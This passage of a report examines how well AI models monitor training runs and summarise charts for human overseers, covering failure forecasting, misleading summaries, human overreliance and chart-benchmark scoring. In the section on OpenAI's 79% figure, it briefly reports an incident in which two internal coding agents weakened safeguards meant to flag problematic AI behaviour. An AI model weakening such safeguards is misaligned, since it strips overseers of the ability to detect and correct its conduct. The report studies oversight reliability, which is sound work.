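Better chart reading would not solve this problem, since the models had the numbers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that earlier warnings may be found outside the loss curve, in the training data, the trained model's outputs or its gradients (the calculated adjustments to its parameters). An overseer who wants early warning of a failure should therefore give the monitoring model more than a loss chart.

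The results are less informative about brief spikes because the main test uses averages, each covering 200 steps in a run of 10,000. If the loss jumps from 3 to 9 for four steps, the average rises only to 3.12, although the spike would be obvious on a chart of every step. Averaging over fewer steps made little difference to the strongest models' forecasts, but it raised the skill of Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model, from 0.46 to 0.66.

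### Learning from other runs

Showing GPT-5.6 Sol complete curves from similar earlier runs helped it most. For 125 questions, the researchers searched a database for the three runs with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the same sweep, and added their curves to the prompt. With 1,726 runs in the database, this cut the error on loss curves by 39%. With only 17 runs, it cut the error by 10%, which could be due to chance. The larger database helped because it was more likely to contain a close match.

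The benefit did not depend on a language model. A curve fitter called FT-PFN, given the same three runs and the settings, scored 0.82, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.80. Both had data on how similar runs had continued, just as Chatwoot's engineers can look up whether a high load was harmless last time.

Tools were less useful. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as agents that could open files, run code and, in some tests, search the literature. This cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer and changed the skill score by at most 0.11 in either direction.

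A model can also use information that isn't in the curves yet. In the 72 runs the researchers trained themselves, the code change took effect only after the first 20%, so its effect wasn't visible in the curves the models were given. From a description of the change, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs. Choosing whichever run was ahead at the time would have been right in 46% of them. But all 36 pairs tested the same change, so recognizing that it was harmful could be enough to get every pair right. On 33 pairs whose runs differed in how the learning steps shrank towards the end, Claude was right 73% of the time.

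Good forecasts can save computing time. The researchers replayed ten pretraining sweeps with 85 runs in total and had GPT-5.6 Sol choose one run from each to finish. On average, the gap between the chosen run's final loss and the best in its sweep was no more than 1% of the sweep's range. This took about two thirds less computing time than finishing every run. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning sweeps, the model's choices were no better than keeping the runs that were ahead at the time.

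### OpenAI's 79% success rate

OpenAI's own results seem much better. In *The jagged frontier*, a November 2026 update on its use of AI in research, OpenAI reported that its agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs for problems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), this is an estimate of how often they succeeded without human intervention between 1 August and 18 October. The equivalent figure for writing the code that runs and serves models was 25%.

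The 79% figure depends on how OpenAI judged success. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes of research tasks and left out the uncertain ones. It has since updated its method, so the same rules may not apply to the November figure. Leaving out uncertain outcomes can make monitoring look more reliable than it is, because a subtle problem that everyone misses is hard to count as a failure.

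The two results also measure different abilities. Zhao and colleagues asked for a warning before a run failed, but an agent with a monitoring task can succeed by noticing a crash after it has happened or by reporting that a healthy run is healthy. In the example with 20 failing runs out of 100, an agent that always reported "healthy" would be right 80% of the time. The best method from Tea Leaves would be right about 72% of the time, even though it misses more than half of the failures. The share of runs with problems at OpenAI may be quite different, but without knowing that share, we can't tell from a 79% success rate how many problems the agents catch.

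The two settings differ in other ways too. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and probably pick ones they expect the agents to do well. A coding agent can often investigate a problem by opening logs and checking the code, while the models in the main Tea Leaves test gave a single answer from fixed material. Some of OpenAI's agents may also have used newer models than GPT-5.6 Sol.

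A success rate on ordinary tasks does not rule out rarer, more serious failures. EconoTimes mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

A lab could test its own monitoring agent by replaying the logs of old runs, both failed and healthy, without revealing how they ended. The lab could then measure how many failures the agent catches, how early it catches them, and how many healthy runs it would have stopped.

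## What people do with an AI summary of the data

Replaying old training runs would show a lab how often its monitoring agent is right, but not whether the researcher who reads the agent's report would notice a mistake. People often use a summary to decide whether to look at the data at all, as Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues point out in *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe time series. A summary also includes only some of the values and adds a judgement, so it can mislead even when most of its numbers are right.

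### How a summary misleads

The most dangerous mistake is to report a reading as safe when it has crossed a limit. In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had models write daily reports on people with dementia from sensors in their homes. One patient's systolic blood pressure was 177 mmHg, above the limit of 140, but the model wrote that blood pressure "remained within normal limits". For another patient, the model reported high blood pressure but gave a peak of 150 between 13:00 and 13:30. The real peak was 188 at 14:36, and the pressure was still 178 at 17:55. A doctor using that report to check whether a medicine had caused the rise would have looked at the wrong hour.

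A model can also get the direction of a trend wrong. *ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4 describing Google's share price as rising throughout 2008, although it fell that year.

Mistakes in units and powers of ten are easy to overlook in a sentence because the number has no axis beside it. *ParseBench-2* (2026), which tests software that extracts content from documents, includes the case of 412.5 becoming 41.25, and also counts omitting a chart's title and unit note as an error.

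Some summaries leave out the event the overseer most needs to know about. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 often failed to mention large peaks, using words like "fluctuate" instead. An engineer who reads that traffic fluctuated overnight wouldn't suspect an outage. Models also flag normal events as abnormal. In *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), a model could flag a spike in a building's airflow that an expert would expect on a hot summer day.

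A summary may also offer a cause that isn't in the data. In *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT attributed changes in cars' fuel efficiency to the oil crisis and emission rules, although the dataset contained neither. Such an explanation may be true, but nobody can check it against the chart. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026) warns against inferring outside causes from a single signal. A summary does this when it attributes a rise on one panel to a software release.

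Finally, a number can be more precise than the chart allows. *Chartography* (2026), the paper on Surge AI's test of specialised charts, lists unjustified precision among the likely reasons for wrong values. If one pixel on a log axis changes the value by 5%, a chart can support "about 240 to 265 milliseconds" but not "251.3 milliseconds". *ParseBench-2* treats a range such as 410–415 for a true 412.5 as a minor error. A range is often more useful to an overseer than a single number, because it shows whether the reading is precise enough to answer the question.

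### A false alarm and a hidden breach

Suppose a panel shows response times on a log axis with ticks only at 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, and the alarm limit is 300. A misreading can put the value on the wrong side of the limit in either direction:

| True value | Position between the ticks | Mistake | Reading | Summary | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 40% of the way up | Reading the axis as linear | 460 | Over the limit | Within the limit |
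| 309 | 49% of the way up | Snapping down to the nearest tick | 100 | Within the limit | Over the limit |

Reading the axis as linear puts a mark 22% of the way up at 300, when its true value is 167. Every true value between 167 and 300 would therefore raise a false alarm.

Snapping to the nearest tick hides a narrower range of breaches, from 300 to 316, because anything above the halfway point of 316 snaps to 1,000. But a response time that rises slowly will pass through this range just after it crosses the limit, so the overseer would miss the earliest warning. A model that always rounded down to the last tick below the mark would hide every breach up to 1,000.

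Even a careful reader may be unable to settle the second case. If the two ticks are 120 pixels apart, the mark for 309 is 1.5 pixels above the limit. With a 5% margin, a reading of 309 could be anywhere from 294 to 324, a range that includes the limit. The summary should therefore give that range and recommend checking the recorded value.

The wording also affects whether anyone can spot the mistake. Someone who reads "100 milliseconds" beside the chart may notice that the mark is halfway up the panel, but "within the limit" gives them no number to compare with the chart.

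Small errors near a limit can also make a summary miscount cases. *Chartographer* (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o how many bars in a chart exceeded 0.25, and all three correctly answered 2. On an altered version, where several bars ended close to 0.25 and the correct answer was 3, they answered 4, 5 and 1 respectively.

### Counting the errors

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 each summarise 20 line charts. They found 199 errors in the 1,083 sentences of the 80 summaries, an average of about 2.5 per summary.

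| Kind of error | Share of the 199 |
|---|---|
| Important detail left out | 22.1% |
| Trend in the wrong direction | 22.1% |
| Wrong highest or lowest point | 12.6% |
| Empty or irrelevant statement | 12.1% |
| Relationship between lines confused | 10.0% |
| Size of a change misjudged, such as a small dip called "significant" | 9.1% |
| Trend starts or ends at the wrong time | 4.0% |
| Cycle reported where there is none | 3.5% |
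| Wrong number | 3.0% |
| Steady data called unsteady, or the reverse | 1.5% |

The models received the data table and a written specification of the chart, not an image, so none of these errors came from misjudging the position of a mark. Wrong numbers were rare, but Wang and colleagues attribute this to the models seldom including numbers that had to be calculated. A test that scores only the numbers in a summary would miss most of these errors.

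The error rate depends heavily on the charts and on who counts the errors. In a second test, with 75 charts and different annotators, GPT-4 made 0.48 errors per sentence, compared with 0.18 for the four models together in the first test. All these models are also old.

Zhou and colleagues obtained a much better result. They checked about 2,900 descriptions by Gemini 2.0 Flash against the data and found more than 98.6% factually correct. They had given the model the numbers, a plot, and the average, minimum and maximum. Most of the series were also short, with fewer than 30 values on average. The researchers checked only what each description said, so an accurate one that left out a spike could still pass. Even so, the result shows that a model can write reliable sentences about data when it is given the main facts.

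To measure omissions directly, Shukla and colleagues used fixed medical limits to list the abnormal readings on 100 patient-days, then counted how many each summary mentioned. A second model, GPT-4o mini, rated the summaries for clarity.

| Model | Input | Abnormalities mentioned | Clarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Measurements as text | 0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Calculated statistics | 33.3% | 4.0 |
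| Gemma 3 27B | Calculated statistics | 36.7% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plots with the limits drawn in | 45.7% | 2.7 |

Llama's summaries were equally clear whether they included a third of the abnormalities or none. A reader therefore can't tell from the writing whether a summary is complete.

The comparison between kinds of input is less fair than it looks, because the prompt for the measurements as text didn't state the normal ranges, while the prompt for the plots gave both the ranges and the exact phrases that the scoring looked for. Even with the help in the plot prompt, Gemini failed to mention more than half of the abnormalities, which makes its result more worrying. It did report every abnormality that lasted at least 30 minutes, but there may have been very few of these. All the models' scores on them were multiples of 20%, as they would be with only five cases.

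In *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (2026), people corrected video captions by several more recent models and recorded factual errors at rates from 24.9% to 46.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro made fewer factual errors but left more out, and its captions were the shortest. Counting only false statements would favor models that write less, so an overseer who compares models should count omissions too.

### Whether people notice

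Lee and colleagues came closest to studying an overseer who sees a chart and an AI interpretation together. They asked 20 people with no data visualisation experience to explore a dataset about films or cars with ChatGPT, which drew the charts and usually commented on them. Each person did three tasks and wrote down three to five findings per task.

ChatGPT misinterpreted 33 of the 178 charts. In the 60 sessions, the 20 participants tried to verify the data or calculations only three times, although eight of them expressed doubts about ChatGPT in the interviews. Participants usually reacted only when a chart looked broken. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence in the results at 3.7 and their need to check them at 2.9.

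However, all 11 of the participants' false findings came from misreading the charts, not from copying ChatGPT's text. Ten of the 11 charts were cluttered or badly designed. ChatGPT had made both the charts and the text, so the charts weren't an independent check. Two participants got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and revenue that showed opposite trends, because ChatGPT had plotted yearly averages for one and yearly totals for the other. On a monitoring dashboard, separate software normally makes the chart, so comparing it with the summary is a better test.

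People who know the data well also tend to start from the AI's text. In *Understanding How Paper Writers Use AI-Generated Captions in Figure Caption Writing* (2025), researchers received figures from their own papers and three AI captions for each. Most copied large parts of these captions, then refined them.

Reading the summary first may also change what people see in the chart. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of research on text and charts, cites evidence that a caption's wording influences what people take away. *Multimodal Data Comprehension* (2026) cites studies in which a title that didn't match its chart increased bias and led people to misremember the data. An overseer who looks at the chart before reading the summary avoids this influence.

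None of these experiments placed a false summary beside a correct chart and counted how many people noticed. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports a similar experiment with videos. Participants answered questions about the videos with the help of an AI assistant, which the researchers secretly replaced with one that gave wrong answers. Among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to about 20%, but confidence did not fall. Such people gave 45% of the answers about short videos and 60% of those about long ones. An overseer who reads a summary without opening the panel is in the same position.

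Expertise helps people only a little when an AI's suggestion is wrong. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and lay people on decisions about teaching. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the lay people 76%. Both groups did better without a suggestion.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can correct GPT-5 mini on the questions where its confidence was lowest. People saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People also tended to favour the first answer, even when the second was correct.

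The tasks in this study covered general knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and detecting deception, not chart reading, and the participants were not experts. People were also less accurate than the model on the full set of questions, at 50% compared with 69%. They may have more to contribute on charts, but only if they decide to look for errors. People still read clocks better than the best models tested, and at least one expert was right on most of the ARFBench questions that GPT-5 got wrong.

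People find errors when that is their task. In *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025), two reviewers compared AI summaries of financial data with summaries written by people. Both noticed missing information, and one also found figures attributed to the wrong region. But Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in their review of research on AI advice, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, that users are normally trying to finish a task, not to judge whether the AI is accurate. An engineer who has to end an outage is in that situation.

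In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI diagram-drawing tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People used the tool less when they saw more errors. An overseer who seldom checks AI summaries will see few errors and so have little reason to become more careful.

### Confidence scores, warnings and explanations

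A confidence score can direct an overseer to doubtful statements only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's confidence in its right and wrong answers. On a mixed set of questions, a right answer had a higher score than a wrong one about 81% of the time. On the questions about deception, this fell to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Before relying on a model's confidence in its chart readings, an overseer would need to run the same comparison on charts with known values.

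People can accept wrong advice from an AI even when its confidence scores are accurate. In Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), doctors first made their own diagnosis, then saw one from a simulated AI with a confidence score that matched its true accuracy. When doctors had high trust in the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Very low trust was also harmful, because doctors rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

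General warnings have weak and mixed effects, according to Blanchard and colleagues. In one study they reviewed, medical students followed ChatGPT's advice just as much with the standard notice that it can make mistakes as without it. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better and helped people find errors in three kinds of task. A note on a monitoring report could therefore warn that the model often misreads log axes, values close to a limit and panels with many lines.

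Blanchard and colleagues found that explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, perhaps because an explained answer feels complete. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more often, especially when it was wrong, and did not make their decisions more accurate. An AI's step-by-step account of how it read a chart is more useful if the overseer can check each step against the chart.

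### Links to the panel

Blanchard and colleagues report better results for sources, which make an answer easier to check. For a chart summary, the source is the panel. Wang and colleagues built an interface in which pointing at a sentence highlights the matching part of the chart, but illustrated its use with an imaginary journalist and did not measure whether it helped people find errors. In a small test of a similar idea, *VizCopilot* (2025) showed users which files a chatbot drew on for its answer, and 10 of 14 participants spotted an error that was hard to see from the retrieved text.

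Leaving out the AI's verdict may help further. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true in cases where the model was unsure. Showing them only the evidence the model collected raised their accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the model's judgement was correct, and did not lower it when the model was wrong. Other forms of help misled people when the model was wrong. A monitoring tool could likewise show the relevant part of the panel with the limit drawn in, and leave the overseer to decide whether the plotted line crosses it.

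Links help only the people who use them. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical prediction tool that explained its predictions with a gallery of similar patients. People who had helped build the tool liked the gallery, but other users ignored it. Clinicians trusted the tool's predictions even when its developers knew that some were wrong. These are the researchers' own observations, and the paper gives no counts.

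Links from each sentence to the chart also can't reveal omissions, because an event that the summary leaves out has no sentence to link from. Wang and colleagues suggest adding links in the other direction, so that pointing at part of the chart highlights the text about it. An overseer could point at a spike and see whether the summary mentions it.

### Required checks

Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that adapted to how much the user trusted it. When trust was high, the assistant gave reasons why its advice might be wrong or imposed a pause before the user could answer. When trust was low, it gave reasons in favour of its advice. Adjusting the explanations this way reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Pauses made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but no more likely to accept correct advice they distrusted.

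Participants in these experiments reported their trust after every case and learned the correct answer each time. Control rooms usually lack both kinds of information. The researchers couldn't estimate trust accurately from behaviour alone, and an overseer who never opens the panel behind a report of "all normal" doesn't learn whether the report was right. A team could provide that feedback by requiring someone to check a few randomly chosen summaries against the recorded values each week, including some that reported no problem.

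## What the standard chart benchmarks measure and miss

A team can measure how well a model reads the team's own charts by checking its summaries against recorded values. Most teams have no such results when they choose a model, so they rely on the scores that AI companies publish. *Benchmark It Yourself (BIY)* (Palmeiro, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) lists ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum among the tests that companies report with new models. All three use chart question answering, in which a model answers a question about a chart and a grader compares the answer with a key.

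### Four tests

ChartQA dates from 2022 and has 2,500 test questions, half of them written by people. *CHART-6* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChartQA's charts come from websites such as Statista and Pew Research. For numerical answers, ChartQA uses the 5% tolerance that PlotGround and many other tests later adopted.

Wang, Xia and colleagues introduced CharXiv in 2024 because they suspected that tests such as ChartQA made models look better than they were. They took 174 questions from ChartQA and two similar tests and wrote new questions about the same charts. The accuracy of SPHINX V2, an open model, fell from 63.2% on the original questions to 28.7% on the new ones. Most of the other open models in the comparison also did much worse. All the open models, including SPHINX V2, had trained on questions from some of the same collections. The proprietary models lost little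 accuracy.

CharXiv has 2,323 charts from research preprints, with five questions on each. Four are descriptive questions from fixed templates, such as what an axis label is or how many lines the legend has. One of the four is about something the chart doesn't contain, and the correct answer is "Not Applicable". The fifth is a reasoning question, such as which country shows a jump in searches for "cough" and "fever" shortly after April. GPT-4o marks each answer right or wrong, and its marks matched those of human graders 98.5% of the time.

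*ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) aims to test models on questions that are hard to answer from a chart's text. Thirteen researchers wrote 1,162 questions about charts from 184 websites, without help from AI. About half the questions mainly require visual reasoning, such as following a line or comparing shapes. The researchers wanted each question to have a single indisputable answer, so they never asked for a numerical estimate of an unlabelled mark. If a chart had no printed values, they asked only for comparisons. A ChartMuseum score is therefore very weak evidence of how accurately a model reads values.

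EncQA is less well known, but it separates skills that the other tests combine. Mukherjee and Ren paired eight tasks, such as reading a value or finding an outlier, with six ways of showing data: position, length, area, shade of colour, hue and shape. The 2,250 questions cover most of the pairings, but not all, because some don't make sense.

### Scores since 2024

The newest CharXiv results cited here date from June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The wiki page *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* lists the company's CharXiv scores, and the LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* lists its ChartMuseum scores. The post gives two scores for each model and appears to list the score without tools first.

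| Test | Best model when the test appeared | Claude Mythos 5, no tools | Claude Mythos 5, with tools | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning | 47.1% (GPT-4o) | 88.9% | 93.5% | 80.5% |
| ChartMuseum | 63.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 85.9% | 93.2% | 93.0% |

Comparing two models' scores is meaningful only if both had tools or neither did. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, scored 80.5% on CharXiv without tools and 89.9% with them, so with tools it scored higher than Mythos 5 did without them.

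The 93.0% human score on ChartMuseum is based on the majority vote of three researchers from the team that wrote the test, on each of 100 questions. A single person seeing the charts for the first time would probably score lower.

Progress has been slower on ChartQAPro, a later test in the same family as ChartQA. Mythos 5 scored 71.6% without tools and 72.9% with them, within about two points of Opus 4.8.

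Companies also change which tests they report. The multimodal section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes Chartography but not CharXiv or ChartMuseum. An overseer comparing that model with an older one may find no shared test.

### How a high score can hide poor value reading

Many ChartQA questions don't require anyone to judge a position. Mukherjee and Ren's team went through the 1,250 questions written by people and found that 81% could be answered from text printed in the image. Suppose a model gets 97% of those right but only half of the others. Its score on this half of the test would be

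0.81 × 97% + 0.19 × 50% ≈ 88%

GPT-5.4 scored about that much on the whole of ChartQA in a comparison published in October 2026. It may well have done better than 50% on the visual questions, but the overall score can't show whether it did.

Tang and colleagues confirmed the problem by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write down the text in each ChartQA image without seeing the question, then answer from those notes alone. It got 74.1% right, compared with 87.4% when it could see the chart. On ChartMuseum, answering from notes lowered its accuracy from 61.3% to 15.2%.

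EncQA shows what can lie behind similar ChartQA scores. The table gives results for four models from 2024, all within four points of each other on ChartQA:

| Model | ChartQA | Reading a bar's length | Reading a point's position | Reading a shade of colour | Finding the longest or shortest bar | Listing the bars above or below a value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 38% | 54% | 16% | 99% | 91% |
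| InternVL2 26B | 84.9% | 72% | 48% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Molmo 7B | 84.1% | 64% | 60% | 4% | 100% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 81.8% | 64% | 72% | 4% | 99% | 59% |

Each value-reading score rests on only 25 or 50 questions, so only large differences are meaningful, and those matter to an overseer. All four models could find the longest bar, but none could reliably read a value from a shade of colour, as a heatmap requires. GPT-4o was the worst of the four at reading bars but the best at deciding which bars were above or below a given value. A test of value reading would therefore have ranked these models in the wrong order for checking limits.

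An average can also hide two opposite results. In one EncQA task, models had to find the category with an unusual number of symbols. They scored around 50% because they were nearly always right when that category had too few symbols and nearly always wrong when it had too many. An overseer watching for a surge in errors would need a model to find the category with too many.

A model can likewise count the clusters in a scatter plot accurately but fail to locate most of them. Palmeiro and colleagues tested ten models on scatter plots about 600 pixels wide. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 counted the clusters correctly on 99% of the plots in the default design. When the models had to give the centre of each cluster to within 10 pixels, none located more than a quarter of the centres.

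Stanford AIMS Lab displays twelve sample questions from CharXiv, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. Four are about tick labels, such as the lowest one on the vertical axis. Only one requires estimating a number from the marks. It asks for the approximate difference between two curves, and the answer is 0.6. If the key rounds to one decimal place, any true difference from 0.55 to 0.65 would have the same answer, which is a tolerance of about 8%. However, nine of the twelve are descriptive questions, whereas companies usually report the score on reasoning questions.

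Multiple choice raises scores through guessing. Five of EncQA's eight tasks use it. When asked whether two sets of values were correlated, Molmo 7B scored exactly 50% with every encoding, the same as tossing a coin, and those points still count towards its average. If a question has k options and a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of s corresponds to a share of known answers of

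(s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With four options, a score of 60% means that the model knew about 47% of the answers.

Finally, the images are clean. Wang and colleagues removed charts that looked blurry or lacked clear labels. This makes sense for a test of reasoning, but it leaves out the kinds of damage in CHAOS.

Models and people may struggle with different charts, so an overseer can't fill these gaps by judging what people find hard. Verma and colleagues gave eight models six chart-literacy tests made for or completed by people, including 125 numerical questions from ChartQA. The models did worse than people on average, even under lenient scoring, and every model's pattern of errors differed from the human one. The models are old, so the size of the difference in performance is out of date.

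### A false breach that counts as correct

Suppose a service was available 99.95% of the time last month, and an alarm should go off if availability falls below 99.9%. A model reads the chart and reports 99.2%. Its relative error is

(99.95 − 99.2) / 99.95 ≈ 0.75%

The answer passes the 5% rule and would also pass the stricter 2% rule, but it indicates a breach that did not happen. In a 30-day month, the true figure means about 22 minutes of downtime, the limit allows 43 minutes, and the model's answer implies nearly six hours.

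The opposite mistake also counts as correct. If availability was 99.2% and the model reported 99.95%, the overseer would not learn of the outage. Under the 5% rule, even an answer of 95%, or 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month, counts as correct when the true figure is 99.95%.

Relative error, however, depends on where zero is. If the same chart showed unavailability, the true value would be 0.05% and the model's reading 0.8%, which is 16 times the true value. The mark is in the same place and the model has made the same mistake, but its answer now fails. Similarly, a grader that applies the rule to years would accept 1950 for an event that happened in 2015.

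A tighter tolerance isn't a general solution. In this example, the tolerance would have to be below 0.05%, a hundred times stricter than the usual rule, to guarantee that no answer scored as correct falsely reports a breach. That tolerance would reject a reading of 40.1% for a processor load of 40%, an error too small to matter to any overseer.

A model can also get many answers right under the 5% rule without reading the chart. EncQA's values come from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. A program that always answered "50" would be within 5% whenever the true value lay between 47.6 and 52.6, or about 38% of the time. GPT-4o also scored 38% on reading bars. On questions about the average of five such values, the program would be right about 74% of the time, while GPT-4o scored 40% on bars. GPT-4o was probably reading the bars, since it compared them so well.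 But a score based on a tolerance means little unless it is compared with the score of a fixed guess.

### Instructions not to estimate between gridlines

If a benchmark gives full marks for the nearest tick, developers may train models to report that tick instead of estimating the value. *Skill-Decoupled On-Policy Expert Distillation for Unified Vision-Language Models* (Xiong, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) may be an example. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a copy of Qwen3-VL 8B on charts and documents, then had this specialist review its own successes and failures and write a list of rules. One of the rules for charts is to use the nearest labelled gridline or tick, with the instruction "do not estimate between lines".

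Such a rule is understandable given how the researchers rewarded the specialist. The reward for chart questions measured how many tokens the answer shared with the correct one. If the correct answer is 42, an answer of 41 earns zero, the same as an answer of 7. A close estimate therefore gets no credit, while a tick value earns full credit whenever the true value falls on that tick. The researchers also removed punctuation before comparing answers. If this included decimal points, the reward would treat 41.25 and 412.5 as the same number.

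A simple model shows how strongly different scoring rules favour snapping. The axis runs from 0 to 100 with a labelled tick every 10, and the values are whole numbers spread evenly from 1 to 100. One reader snaps, always reporting the nearest tick. The other interpolates, with an error equally likely to be -2, -1, 0, 1 or 2.

| | Correct within 5% | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reader who reports the nearest tick | 50% | 10% |
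| Reader who interpolates | 77% | 20% |
| Share of true values on ticks above which snapping scores higher | 66% | 20% |

Under the 5% rule, which accepts answers within 5% of the correct value, estimating between ticks scores higher than rounding to the nearest tick unless about two thirds of the answers lie on ticks. If answers have to match exactly, rounding scores higher once a fifth of them lie on ticks. People who write questions by hand prefer answers they can state with certainty, and on a chart without printed values those often lie on gridlines.

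The measured effect on ChartQA is small. With the full list of rules in its prompt, the specialist's score rose from 89.64% to 90.60%, or 24 more correct answers out of 2,500. A smaller specialist gained 23 correct answers. Xiong and colleagues did not test the gridline rule separately, so the gain could come entirely from the other rules, which include good advice such as checking which axis belongs to a line. So although there is good reason to think that exact-match training rewards snapping, there is no direct evidence that ChartQA does.

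The rules may still influence a model that is never given them. Xiong and colleagues used the specialist, with the rules in its prompt, to train a general model that works without them. Including the rules changed the general model's ChartQA score by only 0.12 points. A user would not find the instruction in the general model's prompt, and would have to check whether its answers cluster at tick values instead.

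### Scoring that fits oversight

Several other measures would have caught the error in the availability example. Suppose that the chart's axis runs from 99% to 100%:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for a reading of 99.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | Error divided by the true value | 0.75% |
| Share of the axis | Error divided by the range of the axis | 75% |
| Log error of the downtime | Difference between the base-10 logarithms of reading and truth | 1.2, a factor of 16 |
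| Threshold decision | Whether reading and truth are on the same side of the limit | Wrong, a false alarm |

Expressing error as a share of the axis range suits linear charts because it measures how far the model misplaced the mark, but it depends on whoever drew the chart having chosen a sensible range. On an axis from 0% to 100%, the same error of 0.75 percentage points would be only 0.75% of the range, though nobody could read the difference between 99.9% and 99.95% from such a chart. Palmeiro and colleagues use a similar measure, distance in pixels.

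Log error suits quantities that span several powers of ten. An error of 0.02 is a factor of about 1.05, which corresponds to the usual 5% tolerance, and an error of 1 is a factor of ten. Log error treats a reading of twice the true value and a reading of half of it as equally wrong, whereas relative error counts the first as 100% and the second as 50%. Log error is undefined when the true value is zero, so a test would have to score outages separately.

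EncQA also measures how far off wrong answers are, using a symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average of the true value and the reading. This distinguishes small errors from large ones, but for the availability example it again gives about 0.75%.

For an alarm, the threshold decision matters most, and a test should count its two kinds of error separately. The missed-alarm rate is the share of real breaches that the model reports as safe, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that it reports as breaches. Overall accuracy can hide missed breaches, as with the hypothetical agent that called every training run healthy.

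A test needs many breaches to measure a low missed-alarm rate. If a model catches all 20 breaches in a test, its true missed-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that bound to 1%, the model would have to catch about 300 breaches without a miss. There are rarely that many real incidents, so most of the test charts would have to be synthetic.

A tester could also ask the model for a range instead of a single number. If the ranges are supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time but do so only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident. The tester also has to record how wide the ranges are, since a model could always be right by answering "between 0% and 100%".

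### Why the existing benchmarks are still useful

The established tests are still useful because anyone can run the same questions on a model from 2024 and one from 2026, which is impossible with a company's private dashboards. On CharXiv, the best reasoning score without tools rose from 47.1% to at least 88.9% in about two years. Scores on ChartMuseum also rose, and better text recognition alone is unlikely to explain the increase, because a model working only from the printed text scored 15.2%. Models have become much better at comparing shapes and following lines, and both skills are useful for oversight.

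The tests also take little effort to reuse. Writing and checking ChartMuseum took about 400 hours, but that work only has to be done once, and a model can grade the answers. A team can use low scores to rule models out before testing the rest on its own charts, because a model that often fails to find the right line on a clean chart is a poor candidate for reading a crowded dashboard.

That second step needn't cost much either. Palmeiro and colleagues generated their charts with software and spent about $666 on 258,750 requests, roughly a quarter of a cent each. Newer and larger models may cost more per request, but testing a few hundred charts in a team's own dashboard style would still be affordable.

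### Which failures the tests cover

The table rates how well each benchmark covers the main failures. "Directly" means the test isolates the problem and allows a separate score for it. "Partly" means some questions could expose the problem, but the score doesn't separate it from other problems. The ratings are judgements based on how each test works. The last column lists a specialised test where there is one.

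| Failure | ChartQA | CharXiv | ChartMuseum | EncQA | Specialised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading a value between ticks | Partly | Partly | No | Directly | PlotGround |
| Snapping to ticks | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | MeasureBench |
| Misreading a log axis | No | Partly | No | No | PlotGround, partly |
| Attaching a number to the wrong line | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | TerraArt |
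| Misreading a gauge | No | No | No | No | MeasureBench |
| Falling for a misleading design | No | No | No | No | Misleading ChartQA |
| Misreading a damaged image | No | No | No | No | CHAOS |
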